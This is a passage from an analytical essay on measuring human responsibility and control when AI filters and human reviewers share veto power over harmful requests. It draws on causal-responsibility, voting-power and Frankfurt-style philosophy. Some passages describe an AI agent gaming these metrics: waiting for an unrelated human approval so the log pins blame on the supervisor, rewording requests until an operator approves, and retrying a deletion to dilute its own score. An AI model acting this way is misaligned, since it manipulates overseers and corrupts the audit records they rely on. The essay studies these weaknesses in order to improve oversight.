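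| Braham and van Hees, minimal sets only | 1/13 | 3/13 | 1 |
| Braham and van Hees, preferred version | 11/23 | 3/23 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 3/5 | 1/10 | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all five the same score, because two other refusals would have to change before any one of theirs became pivotal. Braham and van Hees calculate two versions of their measure. The first counts only minimal sets, which contain nothing superfluous, and gives the reviewer a count of 1 and each model a count of 3. They reject this version because the reviewer can block the request alone, which the models can only do together. Their preferred version gives the reviewer a count of 11, because the reviewer's refusal is necessary in every set that includes it and at most two models. The reviewer's Shapley value is three-fifths, because fewer than three models join before the reviewer in three-fifths of the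 possible orders.

A company could therefore report that its reviewer had 8%, 48% or 60% of the credit for the same refusal, and each figure would be correct under the measure the company chose.

### Copies of the same filter

Suppose the company now runs m filters, any of which can block a request, and they and the reviewer all refuse the same request. The reviewer's refusal becomes pivotal only if all m filters change their verdicts, so its degree of responsibility is 1/(m + 1). The measure from Braham and van Hees gives the same result, because each refusal is necessary only in the set that contains it alone. So does the Shapley value, because only the first party to join adds anything. The reviewer's share is therefore 1/2 with one filter, 1/4 with three and 1/10 with nine, even though in each case the reviewer has read the same request, made the same decision and had the same power to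 refuse.

If the company installs three identical copies of the filter that always agree, the system still stops 98 of the 100 harmful requests, and it would still stop 8 fewer without the reviewer. But the reviewer's total falls from 44 to 8 + 72/4 = 26, and it would approach 8 as the company added more copies. If the company instead kept a single filter and hired a second reviewer who copied the first, the humans' total would rise from 44 to 8 + 48 = 56.

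Whether copies should count separately depends on what they are copies of. Braham and van Hees describe three firms that each dump a different toxin into a river. Any one of the toxins would have killed the fish, so each firm's share is 1/3. Firm 1 then buys Firm 3's business and dumps both toxins. Counting by firm would give the two remaining firms 1/2 each, which Braham and van Hees find wrong because the same toxins went into the river. They instead treat each action as if it had its own player and add up each firm's shares, so Firm 1 has 2/3. By this reasoning, a company that owns three filters should have 3/4 of the credit when all three filters and the reviewer refuse.

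Three copies of one model, however, should count once if they run on the same input with no randomness, because they make one decision and deliver it several times. A request that fools one copy will fool them all, so none can make up for another's mistake. Three toxins are different, since each would have killed the fish even if the others had turned out to be harmless. The copies are more like amounts of a single toxin, which Braham and van Hees count in units. If one firm dumps 2 litres and another dumps half a litre, the unit is half a litre and the firms' shares are 4/5 and 1/5. Pouring the 2 litres from four cans instead of one would not change those shares.

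Copies with different prompts, or with some randomness in their answers, are harder to count because they sometimes disagree. One solution is to treat all the AI filters as a single party. Identical copies then leave the reviewer's Shapley value at 44, as they should. But suppose the three filters are independent and each stops 90% of harmful requests. Together they would stop 99.9 out of 100, and the reviewer would raise this to 99.98. The reviewer's share is then ½ × 80 + ½ × 0.08 = 40.04. With only two parties, the reviewer's share can never fall below 40, half of what the reviewer would stop alone, even though removing the reviewer would now let through less than one extra harmful request in a thousand. Counting every filter separately makes the reviewer look less important whenever the company adds a copy, while grouping them can hide that the reviewer has become almost unnecessary.

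Engineers may in any case want these numbers to be low. Chockler and Halpern point out that a fault-tolerant system must not let any component have a high degree of responsibility, because a component with a degree of 1 is one whose failure changes the outcome. They apply this to checking software. If a program has to reach some condition at least once and does so at three points, each point has a degree of 1/3, and the program can survive the failure of any two. So a company that adds independent filters until its reviewer's share is small has made harmful requests less likely to get through, and has not taken away the reviewer's power to refuse them. (It has also made the system less tolerant of mistaken refusals, since any one filter can now stop a harmless request.)

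A low degree can also make a system look safer than it is. If three identical filters and a reviewer all refuse a request, each refusal has a degree of 1/4, which suggests that any three of them could fail and the request would still be stopped. But the filters share every flaw, so a request that gets past one gets past all three, and only the reviewer can stop it.

### Decisions made over time

So far each party has made one choice. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study agents that make a series of choices, each with limited information about what the others are doing. They find that under the usual formula, an agent can lower its score by planning to do wrong again.

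In their example, an assassin has two chances to poison someone's water and uses the first. If the assassin would not have tried again, changing that one action would have saved the victim, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1. If the assassin planned to use the second chance whenever the water was not yet poisoned, two things would have to change to save the victim, and the degree falls to 1/2. The degree of responsibility of an AI agent that deletes a database would fall in the same way if its program made it try again after every failed attempt.

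Their solution is to leave an agent's own backup actions out of the count. Suppose that preventing the outcome means changing c actions that form the cause and also fixing b actions that agents would otherwise have taken in response. If m of the c actions and w of the b actions belong to one agent, that agent's score changes from

m / (c + b) to m / (c + b − w).

For the assassin with the backup plan, c, b, m and w are all 1, so the score rises from 1/2 to 1. The full measure is a weighted average of such scores over the different ways the outcome could have been prevented, and the user chooses the weights. This measure removes an agent's incentive to dilute its own score, but agents can still dilute each other's. For example, a reviewer who refuses a request that m filters also refuse still scores only 1/(m + 1).

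Triantafyllou and colleagues also object to some of what the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts as a cause. Suppose an operator can lock only one of two databases, and an AI agent watches which one the operator locks and then deletes the other. If we hold the agent's target fixed, the operator could have saved it by locking that database instead, so the operator's choice counts as a cause of the deletion. But the agent would then have deleted the other database. In the original example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Their own definition does not count the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because a different choice by the assassin alone would have saved the victim. This is a clear improvement for anyone who wants to measure human control, since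 it does not give people credit for choices that an AI agent was ready to work around.

The researchers tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two simulated players, using 250 games that one team failed to win. With six cards per player, that team made 12 choices in each game. In most of these games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counted at least two choices as parts of causes even though the player would have faced a different situation in the imagined alternative. Correcting such errors changed the players' scores by a total of at most 50% to 112%, depending on how the scores were calculated. In one drawn game, the team could have won in 19 ways, and most of the responsibility moved from one partner to the other as the weights took more information about these ways into account. The researchers knew every player's strategy and every card, so the scores differed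 entirely because of the choice of measure.

They found these scores by searching every possible combination of actions, which is too slow for most real systems. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) instead uses a tree search to approximate the scores within a limited computing time. The method is meant for cases such as a car that injures a pedestrian while an autopilot drives and a human oversees it. On three card games, it nearly always did better than random or exhaustive search given the same computing time. But a good approximation was sometimes impossible, even with unlimited computing time, when the record of a game contained too little information about the chance events behind it, as an accident investigator's records often would.

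### Grading responsibility from a log

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, build the degree of responsibility into an audit system for groups of AI models, robots and human supervisors. Each party signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states what effect it intends. The system keeps the messages in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. After an accident it goes through three steps:

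1. It discards every command whose effect never reached the outcome.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of remaining commands and omissions whose change would have prevented the outcome, and gives each member of a set with n elements a grade of 1/n. (If the test also holds other facts fixed, these add to n.)
3. It runs the incident again with those changes, to confirm that the accident would not have happened.

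Two simultaneous commands that were each enough to produce the outcome get a grade of 1/2 each, and a command that arrived too late gets 0. Du and Chen state that the grades are not shares and need not add up to 1. Audita separately checks whether each party broke a duty, and finds a party culpable only if that party both broke a duty and helped cause the harm.

In one set of experiments, Du and Chen used teams of language models that solved school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers and a verifier. The experiments covered three collections of 480 cases, some with deliberately added faults, and measured each method's error as the distance between its scores and the correct ones. Asking a language model to find the component at fault gave an error of 0.589. Changing one step at a time gave 0.408, the Shapley value 0.223, and Audita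 0.159 even without access to the right answers. In 138 of the 145 failures across the three collections, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so a method that names only one component nearly always misses another. When Du and Chen repeated the comparison with a weaker language model, the Shapley value did better than Audita, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

They also simulated factory incidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents, and Audita made no errors on them. In 300 incidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while language models assigned blame every time, although the prompt included "none" as a possible answer.

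The experiments are good evidence against looking for a single culprit, but they can't show that 1/2 is the right grade for each of two sufficient commands. The "correct" scores came from Chockler and Halpern's formula combined with a test of duties, which is also what Audita calculates, so the Shapley value was bound to do badly wherever it disagreed with that standard. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

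Audita's treatment of missing evidence is useful whichever measure a company prefers. If someone deletes one of two sufficient commands from the log, the system can still detect the gap, and it reports the other command's grade as a range from 1/2 to 1. A company with gaps in its records could likewise report its reviewers' share as the range consistent with the surviving evidence.

More troublingly, a party can raise someone else's grade without touching the log. Suppose an AI agent follows the rule "cause harm only if this person's message arrives". The person's harmless message is then a genuine but-for cause of the harm, with a grade of 1. In 600 simulated incidents, attackers used such methods to raise an innocent party's grade to 1 every time, although Audita never classified the victim as culpable. An AI agent could do this to a human supervisor by waiting for some unrelated approval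 before it acts. The log would show the approval as a human choice with the highest possible degree of responsibility, even though the supervisor had no idea what it would set off. A high grade is therefore poor evidence that a human was in control.

The method's running time roughly doubles with each extra command it has to consider, so it can handle only about eight in one second. Du and Chen tested it only on simulated robots. When they moved 31% of the coordination outside the log, the method missed 0.157 of the responsibility.

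### Does causation come in degrees?

The measures that add up to 1 assume that it makes sense to divide up the causation of a single outcome. Braham and van Hees begin with the obvious objection that being a cause may be all-or-nothing, like being pregnant. Philosophers still disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Huzeyfe Demirtas argues that it does, while Sartorio and, more recently, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue that it does not.

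Braham and van Hees accept part of the objection. Suppose a committee needs 51 votes to pass a proposal, and two members with 35 and 20 votes pass it against three members with 15 each. The member with 35 votes is no more a cause than the member with 20, because neither could have passed it without the other. A contribution to a single sufficient set therefore has no degree. But when several sets are sufficient, a choice that is necessary in more of them makes a larger contribution overall.

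A sceptic can accept the counts and still deny that they measure how much each participant caused. The sets show which combinations of choices would have been enough, but it is a further claim that belonging to more of them means having done more. The example of the reviewer and the four AI models supports the sceptic, because the measures give different answers about who did the most. The reviewer ranks below each model when only minimal sets are counted, but above them in the version Braham and van Hees prefer. They have a good reason for preferring it, since the reviewer can block a request alone. But that is a reason to say the reviewer had more power, which a sceptic about degrees of causation can accept.

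Even if the shares are real, they do not determine how to divide responsibility. In another example from Braham and van Hees, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner, and a senior officer who could have overruled the order says nothing. Their measure gives each officer a share of 1/2, but they think the senior officer is clearly more responsible. A supervisor who lets an AI's harmful decision stand could be in a similar position. Courts do not always divide responsibility. Chockler and Halpern note that if two people break a $100 bottle together and one has no money, American tort law lets the owner recover the full $100 from the other.

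If the sceptics are right that causation doesn't come in degrees, a company can still talk about a "human share", but it has to say what it is counting. The figure could be the number of blocks that depended on the reviewer alone, which is 8 of the 98, or the number in which the reviewer refused, which is 80. It could be the average of what the reviewer adds with and without the filter, which is 44. It could also come from an agreed rule for dividing a bonus or a bill, as when friends split a restaurant bill equally without believing that they all ate the same amount.

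Readers cannot tell from "45% human" alone which of these the figure means, or whether the company has tripled its filters since last year. They can work out whichever figure they need if the company reports that the reviewer alone refused 8 requests, the filter alone refused 18, both refused 72 and 2 got past both. If it uses several filters, it should also report how often they disagree.

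## The chance of being decisive

Shares divide the credit for outcomes that have already happened. A company still deciding how to combine a filter and a reviewer needs to know how likely the reviewer's choice is to determine what happens to a request. Voting theorists have worked on this problem since 1946, when Lionel Penrose published a measure that John Banzhaf developed again in 1965.

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure of a voter's power is the probability that the voter is pivotal, meaning able to change the result alone, if every combination of votes is equally likely. This assumes that everyone votes independently and is as likely to vote one way as the other. With n voters there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the measure is the number of combinations in which the voter is pivotal, divided by 2ⁿ. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to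 trace who controls companies, including measures of this kind.

For a reviewer and a filter there are four combinations:

| Reviewer | Filter | If either can block | Reviewer pivotal? | If both must block | Reviewer pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuses | refuses | blocked | no | blocked | yes |
| refuses | approves | blocked | yes | goes ahead | no |
| approves | refuses | blocked | no | goes ahead | yes |
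| approves | approves | goes ahead | yes | goes ahead | no |

Under either rule, the reviewer is decisive in two of the four combinations of reviewer and filter decisions, so the measure is 1/2. It therefore doesn't distinguish a reviewer who can stop anything alone from one who can stop nothing without the filter's agreement.

The measure doesn't show this difference because it adds together the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it, which Coleman (1968) separates in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*. Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, define the power to prevent action as the probability that a voter's yes was necessary, given that the action went ahead. If either party can block, the action goes ahead in only one combination, and the reviewer's approval is necessary in it, so the reviewer's power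 to prevent is 1. If both must block to stop the action, it goes ahead in three combinations, and the reviewer's approval is necessary in one of them, so the power is 1/3. The power to initiate is the probability that the reviewer could have got a blocked action through, which is 1/3 if either party can block and 1 if both must.

These chances need not add up to 1, and Felsenthal and Machover warn against forcing them to. Suppose a vote needs 11 shares to pass, and the shareholders have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the largest shareholder buys out one of the smallest, its probability of being pivotal rises slightly, from 33/64 to 17/32. But if we divide each shareholder's probability by the sum of all the shareholders' probabilities, the largest shareholder's result falls from 11/23 to 17/36, as if buying a vote had reduced its power. The measure that Braham and van Hees prefer for sharing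 out causation generalises this divided index, so it has the same problem.

### Using the real rates

Assuming equal probabilities treats the filter as if it decided by coin toss. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that any assessment of decisiveness needs both the voting rule and a probability for each combination of votes. In the filter example, either party can block a request, so the reviewer is pivotal only on the 10 of 100 harmful requests that the filter misses, and the filter is pivotal on the 20 that the reviewer would let through. If blocking a request required both to refuse, the reviewer would be pivotal on the 90 requests that the filter refuses. The measure therefore easily distinguishes the two rules when the rates are realistic.

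The reviewer's skill does not affect the figure of 10, because being pivotal depends only on what the others do. It does affect how the 10 pivotal verdicts divide into 8 refusals that stop a harmful request and 2 approvals that let one through. With equal probabilities these two numbers would match, since each pivotal refusal can be paired with a case in which the voter approves and everyone else votes the same way. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) points out that they can differ when the probabilities are unequal.

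People can be pivotal and still rarely stop a dangerous command, as Anthropic's comparison for Claude Code shows. If the testers and the classifier had each had a veto, the testers would have been pivotal on the 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. That is 11%, almost the same as for the invented reviewer. But the testers stopped only 6 of the 116, whereas the reviewer stops 8 out of 10.

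### Shared blind spots

The figure of 8 blocks for the reviewer assumes that the two checks judge independently, which may well be false. The company may have trained its reviewers on the same examples of harmful requests it used to build the filter. Some requests may also be disguised well enough to fool almost anyone. *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters* (Klößner and Schmidtchen, 2013) shows that the votes of independent voters can be correlated merely because of the range of situations they vote on.

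Suppose that 90 of the 100 harmful requests are plain and 10 are disguised. The filter stops every plain request and no disguised ones, and the reviewer stops 79 of the plain requests and 1 of the disguised ones. The overall rates are still 90% and 80%, and neither party influences the other, but the reviewer now catches only 1 of the 10 requests that the filter misses.

| Of 100 harmful requests | Independent errors | Shared blind spots |
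|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 72 | 79 |
| Only the filter refuses | 18 | 11 |
| Only the reviewer refuses | 8 | 1 |
| Both approve | 2 | 9 |
| System stops | 98 | 91 |
| Reviewer is pivotal | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewer's credit under equal splitting | 44 | 40.5 |
| Outcome matches the reviewer's verdict | 82 | 89 |

The total matters most to anyone a harmful request could hurt. It falls from 98 to 91, so more than four times as many harmful requests get through.

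The but-for credit, which falls from 8 to 1, measures what the company would lose by removing the reviewer and changing nothing else. A designer should read it together with the number of pivotal requests, which stays at 10 and is the most that any reviewer could add to this filter. A reviewer who stops 8 of these requests has little room to improve, but one who stops only 1 could stop up to 9 more, so the company would do better to train such reviewers on disguised requests than to dismiss them.

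The result of equal splitting hardly changes with the overlap, and it can even mislead a company choosing between reviewers. Another reviewer might stop only 50 harmful requests, but those 50 might include 8 of the filter's 10 misses. Equal splitting would give this reviewer 8 + 21 = 29, well below 40.5, although the system would again stop 98.

Testing the reviewer alone would not reveal the problem either, since the reviewer stops 80 out of 100 requests in both columns. The company has to test its reviewers on the requests that the filter missed.

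### Power, luck and getting one's way

The last row of the table shows that, surprisingly, the outcome matches the reviewer's verdict more often when the system is worse. With independent errors, it matches on 82 requests, because all 80 refusals take effect and so do 2 of the 20 approvals. With shared blind spots, it matches on 89, because the reviewer agrees with the filter more often.

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability. Mexico's interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, which in Barry's view makes Mexico luckier but no more powerful.

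If the reviewer's and the filter's errors are independent, the reviewer wants to stop 80 harmful requests, and the filter would have stopped 72 of them anyway. The reviewer is therefore lucky in 90% of these cases and decisive in 10%. If the reviewer and the filter share blind spots, the figures are about 99% and 1%.

Barry distinguished power from being decisive in a particular case. On his account, an actor has more power the more opposition they can overcome, whether or not they meet any. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, writes that other people's preferences affect an actor's luck and decisiveness but not the actor's power. A reviewer with a veto can override the filter's approvals but not its refusals. If engineers improved the filter until it missed 1 harmful request in 100, the reviewer would be pivotal on 1 request instead of 10 but would have the same power.

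A company therefore has three counts to keep separate. The reviewer is pivotal on 10 requests. They stop 8 of those, or 1, or none if they approve everything. They see their verdict carried out on 82 or 89 requests, mostly because the filter agrees with them.

Dowding also thinks that some groups are "systematically lucky". Capitalists, for example, often get what they want without acting, because elections keep governments from threatening the economy. Lukes and Haglund object that chance is a poor explanation when outcomes match somebody's interests year after year. Capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business, and past political choices put them in a position to do so. Lukes and Haglund argue that calling this luck treats inequality as something outside politics.

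Their objection matters for the 72 shared refusals. The filter's agreement is luck in Barry's sense for the reviewer, but not for the manager who decided what the filter should refuse, even though the manager also gets the desired outcome without further effort. Dowding's test distinguishes the two, because people who are merely lucky cannot respond when someone challenges their interests. If the company replaced the filter with a laxer one, the reviewer could make up for it only by catching more requests, while the manager could change the rules back.

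### Credit for votes that nobody needed

Another objection to the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is that it gives voters no credit when their votes were redundant. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh imagines three parties and a rule that a proposal passes only if Party 1 and at least one other party vote for it. Party 1 is pivotal in six of the eight combinations of votes and each of the others in two, so their scores are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. If all three vote no, none of them is pivotal, although each helps to cause the result, like two assassins who shoot at once. Abizadeh concludes that power includes partial efficacy, which means helping to bring about an outcome that one could not have changed alone.

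Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, turn this into a formula. In each combination of votes, a voter's efficacy is:

- 1 if the voter is pivotal
- 0 if the outcome goes against the voter
- otherwise, the average of the voter's efficacy in all the combinations that result when one supporter of the outcome switches sides and the outcome stays the same.

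The measure is called recursive because applying the last rule requires checking smaller combinations, which may require checking even smaller ones. A voter's power is their average efficacy over all combinations, weighted by how likely each combination is.

Take a reviewer and a filter who can each block. If only the reviewer refuses, the reviewer's efficacy is 1, and if only the filter refuses, it is 0. If both approve, either could have stopped the request, so the reviewer's efficacy is 1. If both refuse, nobody is pivotal, and we have to look at what happens when one of them switches. If the filter switches, the reviewer is left as the only one refusing and scores 1. If the reviewer switches, they score 0. The average is 1/2. With equal probabilities, the reviewer's power is therefore

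(1/2 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 5/8.

Abizadeh and Vetta also interpret the score using a random walk. The walk starts with both parties refusing and removes refusals at random. The score is the chance that it reaches a point where the reviewer is pivotal.

The total is also 5/8 under the opposite rule, so it distinguishes the rules no better than the Penrose–Banzhaf measure does. But its two parts are unequal, and they differ between the rules. When either party can block the outcome, 3/8 comes from refusing and 1/4 from approving, and these values are swapped when blocking takes both parties. Penrose–Banzhaf power always splits into equal halves, so it cannot reflect this difference.

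### Postulates for vetoes

Much of the argument for the recursive measure comes from postulates, conditions that any sensible measure of power ought to meet. Renaming the voters should not change their power. A voter should have zero power if and only if they are never pivotal. A bloc should have at least as much power as any member had alone. Abizadeh and Vetta prove that their measure meets these postulates and three more, which concern voters who dominate other voters, give away their votes or quarrel.

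*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) adds five postulates about voters with a veto. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails four of them, the Shapley–Shubik index (the Shapley value applied to voting) fails two, and the recursive measure meets all five.

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure violates two postulates about veto power when three reviewers each hold a veto. Each reviewer is pivotal only if the other two approve, so each scores 1/4, and the three together score 3/4. If they merged into a bloc, it would decide everything and score 1. This violates the postulate that a bloc made up entirely of vetoers should not have more power than its members had in total, since they lose the freedom to disagree by merging. Under the second postulate, if m vetoers can together pass a decision, each should have at least 1/m of a dictator's power. Each reviewer should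 therefore score at least 1/3, but scores only 1/4. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each reviewer 1/3, and the recursive measure gives 5/12.

The gap between the two scores widens as the number of reviewers grows. Among ten reviewers who each hold a veto, the Penrose–Banzhaf score is 1/512 and the recursive score is about 1/10. The Penrose–Banzhaf score correctly gives the chance that one reviewer's verdict makes a difference if the other nine toss coins, since at least one of the nine will refuse 511 times out of 512. It looks absurdly low because each of the ten can still stop any action alone.

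The Shapley–Shubik index fails in another way. Suppose a company requires a human and at least one of two AI models to approve an action. The index gives the human four times as much power as each model. If the company then gives a compliance officer a veto over the action, the ratio rises to five, although nothing has changed between the human and the models. Under the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, the ratio is three in both cases.

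### Does the recursive measure capture power?

A defender of the older measure can agree that both assassins killed the victim and still deny that either had any power over whether the victim died. Partial efficacy concerns what caused an outcome, and the recursive measure averages it over the combinations that might arise. That average may be a good forecast of how much credit the reviewer will earn, but it is a doubtful measure of what the reviewer can do.

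The filter example supports this doubt. With independent errors, the reviewer's expected efficacy on the 100 harmful requests is 72 × 1/2 + 8 + 2 = 46. With shared blind spots, it is 79 × 1/2 + 1 + 9 = 49.5. The score rises even though the system stops seven fewer requests, because an approval that lets a harmful request through counts as fully efficacious. A company that used this measure would have to report the contributions from refusals and approvals separately. The contribution from refusals falls from 44 to 40.5, as it does under equal splitting.

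*Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) raises a similar problem about voters. Suppose three people always vote together, and then one of them begins to decide independently. On the recursive measure, this person now has less power than either of the others. If political equality meant equal power in this sense, this person would have a reason not to think independently. Similarly, a reviewer's measured power falls from 49.5 to 46 when the reviewer stops sharing the filter's blind spots.

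Ingham and Kolodny mainly dispute Abizadeh's claim that the measure explains what is wrong when a majority outvotes the same minority every time. On Abizadeh's view, each member of the majority has more power because others reliably vote the same way. Ingham and Kolodny reply that if we change one person's vote and keep the others fixed, members of the two groups have almost the same efficacy. Abizadeh's claim works only if we suppose that any reason for one majority voter to vote differently would have moved the whole majority too. They compare this with Jones, who prays for rain only on mornings when rain is forecast. Rain usually follows his prayers, but praying gives him no power over the weather.

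With shared blind spots, the filter passes only 1 of the 80 harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. If the reviewer changed one of those refusals into an approval, the filter's verdict would stay the same, so the request would have a 1 in 80 chance of getting through. Someone reading a log of verdicts could easily repeat Jones's mistake and put the chance at 45%, because the filter passes 9 of the 20 harmful requests that the reviewer approves.

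This objection does not refute the formula, because with equal probabilities no vote is evidence about any other. It does show that a company using real probabilities needs more than a table of correlations, whichever measure it chooses.

### Which probabilities, and who chooses them?

Felsenthal and Machover justify equal probabilities by ignorance, either real or deliberately adopted for fairness. That suits a constitution, which has to outlast the opinions of the people who vote under it. It also suits a company that is comparing arrangements before building anything and wants to know what the rule itself gives each party. Once the filter exists, ignorance no longer justifies assuming that it is equally likely to decide either way.

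When the chance of being decisive is calculated from real rates, it depends on which requests are counted. Suppose the 100 harmful requests arrive among 9,900 harmless ones, and the filter passes 10 of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones, or 9,801. The reviewer is then decisive on 9,811 of the 10,000 requests, because they could have refused any request that the filter passed. The company could truthfully say that its reviewer is decisive on 98% of all requests, or on 10% of harmful ones. The first figure mostly measures the reviewer's power to refuse harmless requests. Reporting separate figures for harmful and harmless requests avoids this confusion.

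Whoever picks the test cases has some control over the result. If the company tests its filter on old attacks that it has already been trained to stop, it may find that the filter misses only 1 in 100. The reviewer will then seem almost unnecessary, and the company can argue for cutting the review team. If the company wants to impress a regulator with its human oversight, it can choose new attacks that the filter handles badly. An outside auditor could remove this temptation by choosing the test cases before the filter or the reviewer has been exposed to them.

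The auditor would also need a large test. The reviewer's success on the harmful requests that the filter misses shows whether the two share blind spots. If the filter misses 1 harmful request in 10, a test with 100 of them yields only about 10 misses, and a filter that misses 1 in 100 would need about 1,000 to yield as many. The reviewers should judge these misses mixed in with ordinary requests, because people who know that every request got past the filter will look harder than they do at work.

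## Vetoes that are held but not used

An operator might watch an AI agent for a year with a stop button at hand and never press it. This operator blocks nothing and gets no credit for any block, but may have been able to stop every action the agent took. Whether the operator had control depends on what pressing the button would have done. Moral philosophers have long debated the reverse case, in which a person acts and the backup never needs to.

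### Frankfurt's standby intervener

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, until about fifty years ago both sides in the debate over free will usually assumed that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that this principle is false.

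Frankfurt begins with threats. Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, we excuse him. If he acts for his original reasons, we don't, even if the threat would have been enough to make him do it. So a threat excuses people because it moves them to act, not because it leaves them no choice. A critic could reply that Jones did have a choice, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a person.

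Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather stay hidden. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and can tell from a sign such as a facial twitch what Jones will choose. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide on it and carry it out, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

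Jones could not have done otherwise. But everything happened just as it would have if Black had not been there, so Frankfurt concludes that Black's presence did not change Jones's responsibility. Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, calls this structure "preemptive overdetermination" and traces it back to John Locke's example of a man who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that it is locked.

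### Guidance control and regulative control

Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, uses such cases to separate two kinds of control. People have regulative control over what they do if they have a real alternative. They have guidance control if they steer their behaviour the way people who act freely do, whether or not they have an alternative. Fischer holds that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

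Suppose a driver ignores a sign and turns right into a street that is closed to cars. If the driver had steered any other way, the car's navigation software, which has an old map, would have taken over and made the same turn. The driver has guidance control of the turn, because the driver's own judgment produced it, but no regulative control over where the car went. This reverses the roles in the automatic braking example, since here the driver caused the turn and the software was only a backup.

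Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the full definition that Fischer developed with Mark Ravizza. An action is under someone's guidance control if it comes from that person's own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". To test this, we hold fixed the way the person actually made the decision and vary the reasons. Two things must then be true:

- The person would recognise good reasons to act differently in a range of cases that form an understandable pattern. Someone who sees that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket, but not that $6 million is, would fail.
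- In at least one possible case, the person would act on such a reason.

The driver passes the test if, for example, they would have driven on instead of turning had a police officer been standing in the road. The software's readiness to take over doesn't affect the result, because a turn made by the software would not come from the driver's judgment.

Todd and Tognazzini object that someone can pass this test and fail to recognise the one reason that matters. In their example, Tony recognises that causing pain is a reason not to slap other people, but he cannot see it as a reason not to slap you. His judgment responds to reasons in general, but when he slaps you, it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. They suggest that guidance control should also require the ability to recognise the reason actually present. The reviewer with shared blind spots, who stops 79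 of the 90 plain harmful requests but only 1 of the 10 disguised ones, may be in Tony's position. Under the amended definition, this reviewer could have guidance control when approving plain requests but lack it when approving most of the disguised ones.

### Does the backup leave an alternative?

Critics of Frankfurt's argument try to show either that Jones had an alternative or that he was not responsible. In Fischer's version of the case, Jones votes for Gore, and a device in his brain would have made him do so if he had been about to choose Bush. Jones could still have shown the brain activity that would have triggered the device. Fischer calls this alternative a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it is too slight to matter. If Jones had no alternatives at all, the critics would say he was not responsible. It is hard to see how adding the possibility that a device forces him to vote the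 same way could make him responsible for his free vote.

Other critics, including Michael McKenna, Keith Wyma and Michael Otsuka, argue that Jones had a more important alternative, which was to avoid responsibility for the vote. Wyma compares this to learning to ride a bicycle while his father ran alongside, ready to catch him. Wyma could not have fallen, but he could have wobbled enough to need help. Because he didn't, he thinks the success was his own. Fischer replies that Jones would escape responsibility only by accident, since the device would act before he had voluntarily done anything.

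Another objection, the dilemma defence, concerns how the device could know what Jones is about to choose. If the earlier sign doesn't guarantee the choice, Jones can still begin to choose differently at the last moment. If it does, earlier events determine his choice, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility have no reason to agree that he is responsible. Fischer argues only that if Jones is not responsible in a deterministic case, this is not because he lacked an alternative. He hopes that other philosophers' indeterministic cases also leave only flickers of freedom, but concedes that nobody on his side has found a convincing case with no alternative at all.

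The driver is responsible whichever side is right. The navigation software can take over the wheel but cannot change the driver's mind, so the driver could have tried to steer away. Trying would have been a voluntary act, and it would have made the driver blameless for the turn. This satisfies even Otsuka's principle, which says that people are to blame for an act only if they could have behaved blamelessly instead. For the same reason, a reviewer who wrongly refuses a harmless request is responsible even if the filter would also have refused it.

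An AI would be more like Black if it could influence the person's decision. Suppose an AI agent asks an operator to approve its plans and, whenever it detects that the operator is leaning towards refusal, rewords the request until the operator agrees. If the operator approves a plan on its merits before the agent rewords anything, Frankfurt's argument implies that the operator is fully responsible for the approval, even though the operator could not have refused. Being responsible for a decision is therefore poor evidence that a person could have decided differently, and a company should not treat an operator's approval as proof that the operator could have refused.

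### When the human is the backup

Black gets his way without doing anything, and a human who watches an AI may be in the same position. Someone has standby control if they do not act but would step in if things went against their will. The political philosopher Philip Pettit has developed this idea as part of a theory of freedom, in which people are unfree when they are subject to another's will, even if nobody interferes with them. Pettit calls this subjection domination.

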